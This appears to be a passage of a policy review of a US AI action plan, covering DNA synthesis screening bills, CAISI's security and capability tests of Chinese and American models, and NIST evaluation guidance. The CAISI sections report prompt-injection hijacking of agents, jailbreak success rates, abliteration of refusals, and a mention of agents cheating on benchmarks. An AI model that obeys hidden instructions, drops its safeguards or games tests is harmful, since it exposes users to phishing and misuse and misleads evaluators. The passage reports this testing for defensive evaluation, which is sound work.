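Congress has considered gene synthesis bills for several years without passing one. Franz describes one bill from Senators John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd that went into the Senate's 2023 pandemic preparedness package, and another that would have required federal agencies to buy only from verified suppliers. The leading bill is now S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on January 29, 2026, with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

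S. 3741 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, it would also set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, and order a review of federal authority over biosecurity and then a plan to fill the gaps. Franz adds that the requirement would cover every provider that sells to American customers, and that the government would check compliance through audits and adversarial tests.

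The table compares the reach of the plan, the policy and the bill, S. 3741. The bill would apply to suppliers, regardless of how their customers are funded.

| | The plan's screening bullet | 2026 screening policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University biology department with federal grants | Covered | Covered | Covered through its supplier |
| Institute whose only federal grants are for engineering | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered through its supplier |
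| Biotechnology startup with private investors | Not covered | Not covered | Covered through its supplier |
| Supplier with only private customers in the United States | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

Suppliers that broke the rules would face fines instead of losing grants. Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens* puts the maximum civil penalties at $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations. The regulations would also replace voluntary federal guidelines. Fleetwood, a commentator hostile to the bill, objects that it would give the government authority over sequences that scientists need for vaccines and other countermeasures. Commerce would indeed decide which sequences suppliers must check. But screening is meant to distinguish legitimate customers from others, and a vaccine laboratory with a verifiable identity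 and purpose should still get its order, perhaps after a delay.

The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31, 2026. Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) gives the bill's stated purpose as improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". ChinaTalk describes the bill, from the Republican August Pfluger and the Democrat Chrissy Houlahan, as narrower than the Senate's. The Senate bill includes a review of all federal biosecurity authorities, which goes well beyond DNA orders and gives its sponsors more to negotiate over.

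Neither bill seems close to passing. The Senate sent S. 3741 to its Commerce Committee, and the House sent H.R. 10197 to Energy and Commerce. On November 12 the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged the sponsors to merge the two and aim for a law early in the next Congress. The organization wants the combined bill to cover resellers and benchtop manufacturers as well as suppliers, give the Commerce Department one year to issue binding rules, and require a review of those rules every two years. Members would have to introduce it as a new bill, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

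### Who wants a law

The campaign for legislation has unusually broad support. Scientists, technologists and former officials published the open letter to legislators on mandatory screening on June 3, 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organize the letter, and its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the signatories. They include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; Esvelt and Endy; Dean Ball, who had worked on the plan; and Gerald Parker, a former head of biosecurity at the White House National Security Council.

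The signatories ask for screening of orders and customers, controls on synthesis machines, and records that would let investigators trace a threat that got past screening. They call the evidence on AI's present effect on biological threats "genuinely mixed", and rest their case on the older worry that synthetic DNA is a point in the supply chain where one bad actor could do great harm. They also see "a real possibility" that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons. This makes the letter persuasive to people who disagree about AI, including one signatory, Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

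AI executives give up little by signing the letter because, as ChinaTalk observes, the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers. The suppliers' support is therefore more significant. Signatories from the industry include Emily Leproust, chief executive of Twist Bioscience; James Diggans, who chairs the board of the industry's screening consortium; and Jason Gammack of Ansa Biotechnologies.

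Suppliers that screen want their competitors to have to do the same. Gammack notes that screening costs money, delays orders and occasionally means refusing a sale. He also wants objective standards for deciding which customers are legitimate, since companies now rely partly on subjective judgment, and he argues that rules without audits or consequences would change little. Franz adds that a universal requirement would favor American suppliers, which already lead in security, over foreign ones that don't want to comply.

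Established companies can benefit from rules that they already meet and that newer or cheaper rivals do not. Mehta and Hopkins list regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to its own advantage, among the risks of screening policy. That risk is a reason to watch who writes the technical standards, but it doesn't weaken the case for making every supplier bear the same costs.

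States could act sooner than Congress. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state, but there is no public sign that it became law. The signatories of the June letter encourage states to consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines, to keep the national standard consistent. Gammack, who signed the letter, is more doubtful. He credits California for trying but thinks a patchwork of state laws would be hard to administer and easy to get around.

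### What only a statute can do

The White House has not used all of its power to attach conditions to federal money. It could extend the rule to other research grants and, as Mehta and Hopkins recommend, require screening in federal purchasing. Such conditions would still not affect a company that neither takes federal money nor sells to people who do. The government needs a law that applies to the whole market to make that company screen and to fine it if it doesn't.

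A law would also be harder to undo. A future administration can revise the policy, and researchers and suppliers were already confused once, when a new administration began to replace the 2024 framework. ARI argued in 2025 that Congress should write the screening requirement into law, because suppliers are less likely to invest in screening if they expect the next president to drop the requirement. The group also wanted the law to include a process for updating the rules, so that agencies could respond to new techniques without going back to Congress each time.

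Congress also controls NIST's budget, so it could fund the agency specifically to verify screeners and test suppliers, which the White House policy cannot do. Without that money, S. 3741 could make the shortage worse by giving the government still more suppliers to audit.

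## Did the government test frontier and foreign models for national security risks?

CAISI tested both frontier and foreign models, but it published far more about the foreign ones. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it released five assessments of Chinese models. It also has voluntary agreements with five American developers that let it test their models before release, but there is no public sign of a comparable assessment of an American model since the plan came out. There is also no public sign that a federal agency has based a decision on the test results.

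### Five assessments of Chinese models

The table lists the assessments in order. All of these models were, or were about to become, "open-weight," meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own machines.

| Published | Model and developer | What CAISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Capability, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Behind American models, and far easier to hijack or misuse |
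| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Capability, censorship, adoption | Best Chinese model at its release; heavily censored in Chinese |
| May 1, 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Capability, cost | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Capability, cyber skills, security, safeguards | Probably the best open-weight model at its release |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), tested jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute | Cyber skills | Well below the leading American models, above GLM-5.2 |

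NIST published the first results ten weeks after the plan, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for scoring models). The capability gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

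The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested AI agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, for instance by handling email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

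The plan deserves some credit for this assessment. NIST presented the assessment as a response to the plan, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick began his statement by crediting the plan for it. These attributions are weak evidence on their own, because Lutnick had already told CAISI to do such work in June 2025. But the comparison included GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, so at least some of the testing took place after the plan was published.

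Lutnick also said the results showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking and jailbreak figures partly support that claim, but the capability gap doesn't, because a weaker model can still be safe to use.

In December, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI also asked the model politically sensitive questions in several languages. Its Chinese answers agreed with an average of about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent for its English answers and very few for its Spanish or Arabic ones, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship.

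### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

For the May 2026 assessment, CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI ran the DeepSeek model on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a well-known science test to check for mistakes in the setup.

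When it tested models as agents, CAISI gave every model the same software tools and a fixed budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The budget was one million weighted tokens for the hacking puzzles and for a software test called PortBench, and 500,000 for a test of fixing real software bugs.

To turn the scores into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has a capability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

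pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI estimated the models' capabilities and the tasks' difficulties together, weighting the five fields equally, and put the results on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. At these scores, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model to be roughly level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

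DeepSeek's own technical report had rated the model about equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics contests, beating Opus 4.6 on each by one to five points. But it scored 46 percent on a set of abstract puzzles that developers can't easily train on, compared with 63 percent for Opus 4.6 and 79 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good defense against the charge that it picked tests to make a Chinese model look bad.

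Its cost figures also count against that charge. In September 2025 NIST announced that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026 CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, a result that a department promoting American AI is unlikely to have wanted to publish.

The eight-month figure is still rough, because it gives mathematics, where the models are nearly tied, the same weight as cyber, where they are far apart. The assessment measures the model's capabilities, which matter for the AI race, but it does not test for hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship, so a hospital deciding whether to install the model would want more information.

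### GLM-5.2 and its safeguards

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is broader. NIST (2026) published it on July 17, a month after the Beijing company Z.ai released the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers rather than testing the version Z.ai offers online, which could behave differently, especially on security.

For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. It left the outer safeguards on for the security tests. The table gives some of the capability scores, in percent. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic's models.

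| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | Not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite a software tool in another programming language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
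| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software bugs | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall capability and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capability, which puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but results on PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, suggest otherwise.

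To test security, CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some containing instructions meant to hijack the model. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps generating new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

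In the misuse tests, whether GLM-5.2 refused depended on how CAISI framed the request. CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working exploits in ten tasks without the malicious framing. An attacker who leaves out the reason for wanting an exploit would probably get help.

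GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result is much stronger evidence that the model's safeguards are weak than that it could help someone make a pathogen. Safeguards on any open-weight model are fragile because a user can alter the downloaded model to remove its refusals, a technique called abliteration.

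### Kimi K3 and the joint test with Britain

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the company planned to let people download it. The two institutes tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

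On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The institutes concluded that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone gives it access and tells it to. They noted that their test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to break into.

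Kimi K3 did not reach ExploitBench's most serious stage, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models did so in about 20 tasks on average. The institutes called all of these results preliminary, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability on this one benchmark. They list GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report gave 21.4 percent, so a gap of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

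The network test stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens. The published averages may therefore underestimate Kimi K3, since a model that reasons at great length might have got further with more tokens, and a determined attacker could pay for them.

Other estimates broadly agree with CAISI's, which put the lag at eight months for DeepSeek and six for GLM-5.2, though CAISI changed some of its tests between the two evaluations. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK institute's own analysis found the cyber gap between open-weight and closed models had shrunk during the year. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers.) Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla of a three-to-six-month lag for open-weight models in general, and one by the research group Epoch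 AI of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Foreign influence and critical infrastructure

The plan's bullet on adversaries' AI calls for checking for malign influence, security flaws and backdoors in systems that American businesses and critical infrastructure use. CAISI tested for influence in both 2025 assessments by measuring agreement with Communist Party positions. None of the three 2026 assessments reports a censorship result.

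CAISI's hijacking tests look for security flaws, but they take place in a simulated office. There is no public sign that the government has tested models in a setting like a power station's control room or a hospital, or searched them for backdoors, which are hidden by design. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Its report has a classified annex, and intelligence agencies may well have done more than is publicly known.

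The committee also found that American companies already use these models widely and that much of the use is hard to track. CAISI had measured adoption mainly by counting downloads. DeepSeek downloads rose by nearly 1,000 percent after January 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1 did in its first. Download counts don't show whether a water company, for example, is running a model, which is closer to what the plan was meant to find out.

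The bullet has been partly carried out. CAISI has covered capability and competition well, and influence and adoption to some extent, but it has not publicly covered critical infrastructure.

### American models

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American agreements in August 2024, before the plan, with the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Meta is not among the five companies.

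Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that under the new terms, CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. This access is useful because when a model refuses a request, testers learn about the safeguard but not what the model could do for someone who got past it.

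The assessments of Chinese models show that CAISI gets access to models that ordinary customers don't have. Their tables include scores for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with the outer safeguards turned off. The scores don't show whether CAISI received the models before their release or warned the developers about anything. Developers sometimes describe government testing in system cards, the safety documents they publish with a model, but they decide what to include.

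The plan named cyber risks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI has published cyber scores for American models and some results on how often they refuse biology questions. A chemistry benchmark, which CAISI developed with Scale AI, followed in the autumn. No results on radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons appear to be public, though government testers would have good reason to keep those secret. On the public record, this bullet has been partly carried out.

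In June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a separate, classified process for cyber testing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they give the model to their first trusted partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges who meets it. She proposes that federally funded research centers check the work.

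The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework on August 3, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the start date. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). A few days before the framework was final, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether it was truly voluntary among the open questions, and outsiders can't answer that without seeing the text.

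### Keeping the tests current and finding people to run them

Benchmarks become less useful over time because developers train on public ones and models eventually get nearly everything right. CAISI has responded by replacing the ones it uses. Its 2025 assessments used Cybench and CVE-Bench for cyber tests, but by July 2026 it relied mainly on ExploitBench and its own set of hacking puzzles. It also built PortBench for software.

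The chemistry benchmark, DualChem, is the newest. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Experts wrote the questions, and Scale keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best got roughly 67 percent right. Models often identified a question as potentially harmful and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers didn't find that models refused more when the risk was high and the benefit low.

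The government chose chemistry as the subject, but its partnership with Scale began in February 2025, five months before the plan. The government has so far carried out the bullet on building and updating evaluations, partly through work that would have happened anyway. The bullet has no end date, and CAISI will have to keep replacing tests as long as models improve.

It is harder to judge whether agencies prioritized recruiting AI researchers, but CAISI has had trouble keeping leaders. An Associated Press story on HeadTopics, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026 and that his replacement resigned after a few months.

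By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In late September Trump had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains.

The Associated Press also found that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking for an explanation since August. No known assessment by the center covers a model released in September or later. Newer models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, have since overtaken the ones it assessed. The center may still be testing newer models without publishing the results.

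### What the government did with the results

The Wilson Center's auditors concluded in August 2026 that CAISI had "an operating evaluation function rather than a single report". But they found no public record of how agencies use the findings in purchasing, protecting critical infrastructure or making other decisions. They charitably suggested that this might be because the AI industry itself is confused about which benchmarks are relevant to what.

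This explains part of the gap. Knowing that a model is eight months behind does little to help an official choose software for a benefits office. The hijacking results are more useful, because if one model's agents are 12 times more likely to obey a stranger's hidden instructions, an agency has a practical reason not to connect that model to its email. Some agencies may have acted on these results without saying so publicly, or avoided Chinese models for other reasons.

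Political arguments haven't closely followed the evaluation results either. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, while people in Washington still describe China as catching up or about to win. She thinks measuring the lead can't settle the argument because nobody has decided how large a lead would be enough.

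The government restricted an American model once in 2026. In June, according to the Wilson Center, it used a temporary export control to limit foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system. It acted because Anthropic's partners warned that they had found jailbreaks that undermined the company's controls. There is no public sign that a CAISI test contributed to the decision.

### Testing without the power to delay a release

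Suppose a developer gives CAISI a new model two weeks before launch. On the tenth day, the testers find that it can take over a simulated company network in most attempts. They tell the developer, which can add safeguards, withhold some features or launch on schedule. If a competitor is launching the same week, the developer will be tempted to launch on schedule. CAISI can't order a delay, and if it doesn't publish its findings, customers won't know about the risk.

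The developer can also decline to take part, or hand over the model so late that CAISI has time for only a few benchmarks. The agreements don't require a model to pass any test before release.

The Associated Press compares CAISI's testing with car safety testing. The federal highway safety agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI also runs tests, but it has no authority to set standards that models must meet. Publishing results gives a testing body some influence even without legal powers, because buyers and competitors can read them, but by November CAISI had stopped publishing its results. Its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and critics fear that officials could change or bury findings that the industry dislikes.

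There is still a good case for keeping the testing voluntary. Developers now lend the government versions of their models with safeguards removed, and they might be far less open with a regulator that could use the results to block a product. The tests are also new, and it would be hard to justify blocking a product over a score that moves by several points from one report to the next. A White House that wanted to reward some companies and punish others could abuse a power to block releases, and that power would not stop Moonshot AI in Beijing from releasing Kimi K3.

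These are reasons not to give CAISI a veto, but they don't justify keeping the results secret. Congress could require developers to submit their most capable models for testing and CAISI to publish a summary, while leaving the decision to release with the company. The summary would have to leave out anything that helps an attacker, but the Kimi K3 assessment suggests this is feasible. The two institutes published it seven days after the model's release, with scores and caveats but no instructions for breaking into systems.

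## Did federal agencies get guidance for their own AI evaluations?

Federal agencies got some guidance, but the two most useful documents appear to still be in draft, and no agency has to follow them. The plan has five recommendations under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem". NIST has carried out two, on the science of measurement and on its AI Consortium. The government has partly carried out the other three, on guidelines for agencies, regular meetings and testbeds. The plan called for guidelines on testing AI systems for compliance with existing law, but there is no public sign of them.

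### The draft on benchmark tests

The most important document is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI published the draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. In an automated benchmark, software scores the model's answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* suggests that the method may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, as many government offices are. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the method works best when the answers are easy to check and don't change over time, and less well for subjective questions.

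Smith's summary and a long response from researchers at Princeton University, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), show what the draft asks an evaluator to do:

1. Write down what the test should measure and how the organization will use the result.
2. Choose benchmarks, and record whether each one measures the thing directly or is only a proxy for it.
3. Design the procedure so that the comparison between models is fair, the conditions resemble real use and the cost stays under control. Record the settings, such as the number of attempts at each question.
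4. Run the test, keep track of the results and look for bugs.
5. Calculate how uncertain the score is.
6. Share the details, including results for individual questions and, where possible, transcripts.
7. Claim no more than the test supports.

Internet access is one of the more important settings in step 3, because a model that can search the web may find the test answers there. CAISI has also published research on how AI agents cheat on standard tests.

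### A benefits office with 200 questions

Suppose a benefits office wants to put a chatbot on its website. Staff draw 200 questions at random from last year's inquiries, write the correct answers and ask the chatbot each question once. It gets 20 wrong, an error rate of 10 percent.

With *p* as the error rate and *n* as the number of questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.021

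A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 4.2 percentage points, on either side of the measured rate, so the true error rate is probably between 5.8 and 14.2 percent. If the office had decided beforehand to accept no more than 8 percent, it couldn't tell from this test whether the true rate was within that limit. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 860 questions.

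The office might try to save work by asking the same 200 questions five times. If 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the error rate is still 10 percent, but the margin of error depends on how the wrong answers are spread across the questions. Let *B* be the variance between questions and *W* the variance between repeated answers to the same question. These add up to 0.09, and the standard error is √((B + W/5)/200).

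| Pattern of errors over five runs | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gets the same 20 questions wrong every time (W = 0) | ±4.2 points |
| Half the variance comes from each source | ±3.2 points |
| Every question has the same 10 percent chance of a wrong answer each time (B = 0) | ±1.9 points |

If the chatbot fails the same 20 questions every time, repeating them adds no information about its error rate, but the office can see exactly what to fix. If all 20 are about appeals, for example, the chatbot can pass those questions to a human. When errors are random, repeating the questions gives a more precise estimate of the error rate, but the errors are much harder to guard against.

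A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a test's own questions from accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent. In the first row of the table, the office knows the exact error rate on its own 200 questions, so the margin of error applies only to the wider set of questions people might ask. NIST tested a family of statistical models for such estimates on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases the statistical models measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

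None of these formulas will help if the questions are a poor sample. If staff had made up the questions, the true error rate could easily lie outside the interval. A properly qualified claim would state the chatbot's version, the source of the questions and the interval, and would not call the chatbot "90 percent accurate" on benefits law.

The average also doesn't show how serious the errors are. An eligible family wrongly told not to apply could lose months of support, whereas wrong opening hours are only a nuisance. Even if none of the 200 answers contained an error as serious as the first, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, or 1,500 people a year at 100,000 inquiries.

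### How well the drafts fit what agencies need

The Princeton researchers consider the draft a solid foundation but want it to treat reliability as a separate objective. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The same agent often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next, and a harmless rewording of the instructions could change what it did. They call these findings preliminary, and their comment promotes their own framework, but they seem right about the benefits office. CAISI's draft treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. That is reasonable for ranking models, but an office about to let a chatbot answer the public also needs to know whether the chatbot will answer the same question consistently.

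The draft's main audience is also technical staff at any organization that builds, uses or tests AI, not specifically the government. In a March 2026 briefing for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed the draft under the plan's bullet on guidelines for federal agencies, but the goal on the same slide was to develop guidelines "for frontier developers". NIST also listed there a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. It covers securing AI systems and defending against AI-assisted attacks, so it is only loosely related to evaluation.

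A better match came on August 7, 2026, when NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft, NIST AI 200-2, on how an organization can build an evaluation around its own needs. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organization starts from its objectives and assembles tests, called "events", that produce data on what it cares about. For the benefits office, one event might be the 200 questions and another a trial in which real applicants try to complete a claim. A commentator in Corporate Compliance Insights thinks starting from objectives is meant to prevent a common failure, in which an organization gets good at proving that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk.

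Neither draft appears to have become final by early December 2026. Evaluators can still use the drafts, and some evidently do. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI testing bodies, referred readers to AI 800-2 for advice on evaluating agents. But NIST's practices are voluntary, and would bind an agency only if someone with authority over it, such as the White House budget office, ordered it to follow them.

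The plan's officials also wanted agencies to be able to evaluate AI "for compliance with existing law", and suggested that regulators might eventually use evaluations when applying that law to AI systems. AI 800-2 has sections on objectives, running tests and reporting results, but none on legal duties. Civil rights groups praised its aims in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and hoped to see the work expanded.

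Testing whether a chatbot complies with the law is often harder than testing its overall accuracy. Suppose the law forbids the benefits office from giving older applicants worse service, and 40 of its 200 test questions come from older people. If the chatbot gets four of those 40 wrong, the error rate is again 10 percent, but the margin of error is now roughly 9 points either way. The chatbot could be twice as unreliable for older applicants as for everyone else, and this test might well miss it. An agency would need advice on how many questions to ask for each group and how large a difference would raise a legal concern. The bullet on guidelines has been partly carried out, because NIST has published usable drafts on testing but apparently nothing on these two points.

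### Tools for agencies that buy AI

Agencies also get practical help from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models. The platform includes evaluation tools and is free for agencies, according to GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*. CAISI has since signed an agreement with GSA to support evaluation when the government buys AI for the platform (NIST). This help may do more for a small agency than any guideline, since few small agencies have staff who can build a benchmark.

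Lessons from one agency don't necessarily reach others, though. According to the Wilson Center, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. The finding is about purchasing in general, so it doesn't show that the agencies failed to test what they bought. But if the benefits office discovers that its chatbot handles appeals badly, another office about to buy the same product may never find out.

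### Guidance on AI agents

Testing an agent is harder than testing a chatbot, because an agent can send emails or change records as well as give wrong answers. CAISI began testing agents before the plan. In January 2025 it described experiments on hijacking and released its improved test code. For its hijacking tests, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of files.

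In early 2026 CAISI asked the public which security threats are specific to AI agents, how to measure agents' security, and how to limit and monitor what they can access. NIST counted about 400 responses by late March. CAISI also held a workshop on classifying the ways agents use tools, a first step toward comparable tests. A separate initiative aims to ensure that the next generation of AI can act securely for users and work with other systems (NIST), a description that fits agents.

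NIST listed guidelines on agent security as "upcoming" in March, but no finished version is known. The closest published document is its October guidance on incidents during the training and testing of agents, which is written for AI developers. A federal office that wants to give an agent access to its email therefore has test code and some research, but no government checklist for deciding whether the agent is safe enough.

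### The science of measurement

NIST has done a good deal of research on measuring AI. In November 2025 it reported on a pilot of ARIA, a program that assesses the risks and effects of AI systems in use. The pilot combined different types of data into a single measurement, and NIST said it still had to develop, among other things, how it treats uncertainty in that measurement.

A larger project, the AI Technology Evaluation, followed in July 2026. It grades models on test data that developers haven't seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* reported the launch on July 27 (Kelley (2026)). Participation is voluntary, and the program begins with models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST will publish each model's name, task and score, along with measures of uncertainty (NIST (2026)). A purchasing official could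 use these results if the tasks resemble the agency's own.

On November 24 the center, by then renamed CAISSI, asked for comments on another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the administration's new term for AI, and "uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. Measuring uplift matters for biological and cyber risks because a model can score well on a science exam and still give a would-be attacker little practical help. The center released this draft guidance after the Associated Press had reported a halt to its published research.

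The bullet counts as carried out, but the plan gets modest credit because some of the work predated it. The plan also named DOE and NSF as leads. In August, NIST and DOE's Office of Science agreed to work together on AI under the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for AI in research (Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The program is mainly meant to speed up research, so it may or may not produce better ways of measuring AI.

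### The twice-yearly meetings

The plan called for CAISI to bring federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share good practice in building evaluations. CAISI ran three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after their release, though some may have taken place before the plan came out. NIST (2026) published the findings in a report, NIST AI 800-4. Participants repeatedly asked for more guidance, including on field studies and on monitoring incidents.

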